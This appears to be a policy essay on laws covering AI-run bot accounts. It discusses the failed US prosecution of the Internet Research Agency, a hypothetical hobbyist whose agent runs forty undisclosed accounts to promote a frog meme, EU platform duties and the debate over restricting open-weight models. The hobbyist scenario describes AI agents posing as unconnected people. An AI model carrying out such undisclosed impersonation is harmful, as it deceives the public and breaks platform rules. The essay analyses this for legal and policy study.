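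Laws aimed at operators are least effective when the operator is abroad. In 2018 the United States charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, over the fake American accounts used to influence the 2016 election. The Russians stayed beyond the reach of US courts, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against the one group of companies that had sent lawyers to court. The indictment made details of the operation public and put the people named in it at risk of arrest when they travel, but it could not close any of the accounts.

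### A hobbyist promotes a frog

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a downloaded model and tells an agent to use forty accounts to make a frog meme popular. The accounts pose as unconnected people and don't disclose that an AI writes their posts. The hobbyist drew the frog, earns nothing from it and has no political aim.

Running these bots probably doesn't break any disclosure law in California because, although they deceive people, they aren't used to sell anything or influence a vote. Fraud law doesn't apply because nobody loses money or property. The federal rule on fake followers doesn't apply either, since it requires a commercial purpose. The operator doesn't have to register as a foreign agent because there is no foreign client.

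The answer is slightly less certain in the EU. The fine-tuning is far too small to trigger a developer's duties. The frog is not a deepfake, its captions don't inform the public about anything important, and the duties for users exclude personal projects in any case. However, the Act's definition of a provider can include someone who builds a system under their own name for their own use, and the personal exemption mentions only users. A strict regulator could therefore argue that the hobbyist should have designed the agent to identify itself, though enforcement seems unlikely in such a minor case.

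The hobbyist would almost certainly be breaking the platform's rules on fake accounts and could lose all forty accounts. If the hobbyist had bought stolen accounts, computer crime laws might also apply.

| Change to the example | What it brings in |
|---|---|
| The accounts make false claims to sell a coin that the hobbyist owns | Fraud law, and California's bot law if the accounts mislead buyers there |
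| A toy company pays for the posts | Consumer protection law, and the AI Act's duties for professional users |
| The frog asks Californians to vote for a candidate | California's bot law |
| A foreign government pays for those political posts | Foreign-agent registration, and possibly the ban on foreign election spending |

The model, the software and the forty accounts are the same in every row, which is a fair argument for judging the operator's purpose instead of the technology. But the most important legal distinction can also be the hardest to observe, because a platform or an investigator who sees only the posts may not know whether anyone is paying for them.

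### What the EU requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act requires online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether they contribute to certain "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate. They must also consider how fake or automated use of the service adds to those risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

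The requirement that platforms assess systemic risks is the EU rule best suited to agents on downloaded models, because it doesn't depend on finding the operator or identifying the model. Instagram's risk assessment must cover a botnet run from Tehran on a local copy of Qwen as well as one run from Paris on ChatGPT. The rule doesn't require platforms to remove every bot, and harmless content would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

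The Commission has begun to enforce the law. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about coordinated and automated manipulation around Romania's presidential election, after a court annulled the first round. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly for selling "verified" check marks without properly checking who was behind the accounts, which made it harder for users to judge whether an account was authentic.

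X was fined partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act also entitles approved researchers to request data that platforms don't publish, through a detailed procedure in place since October 2025. If the procedure works, outsiders could study real botnets without running their own, and could test claims such as Meta's that its detection still catches AI-driven campaigns.

Platforms largely judge their own risks in these assessments, and an audit can confirm that a platform followed a sensible process without showing how many bots it missed. The 45-million-user threshold also leaves out small forums and Mastodon servers, which face the same bots but have simpler duties.

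### Restrict the release or punish the misuse?

People who want to restrict releases start from the fact that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and otherwise give more limited access. They add that the absence of catastrophes so far is not evidence of safety, because the first clear sign of danger could come after a model is public. Schiff argues that a company that is careful by itself risks falling behind its competitors, so the rules have to bind every company.

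Opponents of restrictions would punish people who misuse models and leave developers alone. Most people who download a model do nothing wrong with it, and the harmful uses are often crimes already. Critics also distrust the motives of some who favour restrictions. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said that many people's worries about safety are "very genuinely held", but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of which publish their weights. A rule that made publishing weights harder would help the companies that keep their models private.

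That conflict of interest is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A rule that helps OpenAI's business can also prevent an attack with a biological weapon. The case for restricting releases is strong for that kind of danger, because punishment after an attack would come too late and a few frontier models may account for most of the added risk.

The same case is weak for promotional agents. Models that can do the work are already public, so releasing another usually adds little risk. The thresholds in the EU and in the FRONTIER Act would miss many models that run on a home computer, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover thousands of harmless projects. Punishing misuse suits this problem better when the operator is in the country and has broken a law. It does little about operators who are anonymous or abroad, including most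 of the people behind the state campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

Both approaches are harder to enforce across national borders. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Foreign developers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. If a Chinese company ignored these rules, the Commission could fine it and restrict the model's distribution in Europe, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

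An American ban on publishing weights would have the same limit, and could lead operators to use Chinese models instead of American ones. China's 2023 rules for generative AI focus on matters such as content control and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little to restrict what foreign operators do with downloaded weights. An agreement between the main countries where weights are published could close some of these gaps, but the 2025 AI summit in Paris produced no common approach, and neither the United States nor Britain signed its declaration.
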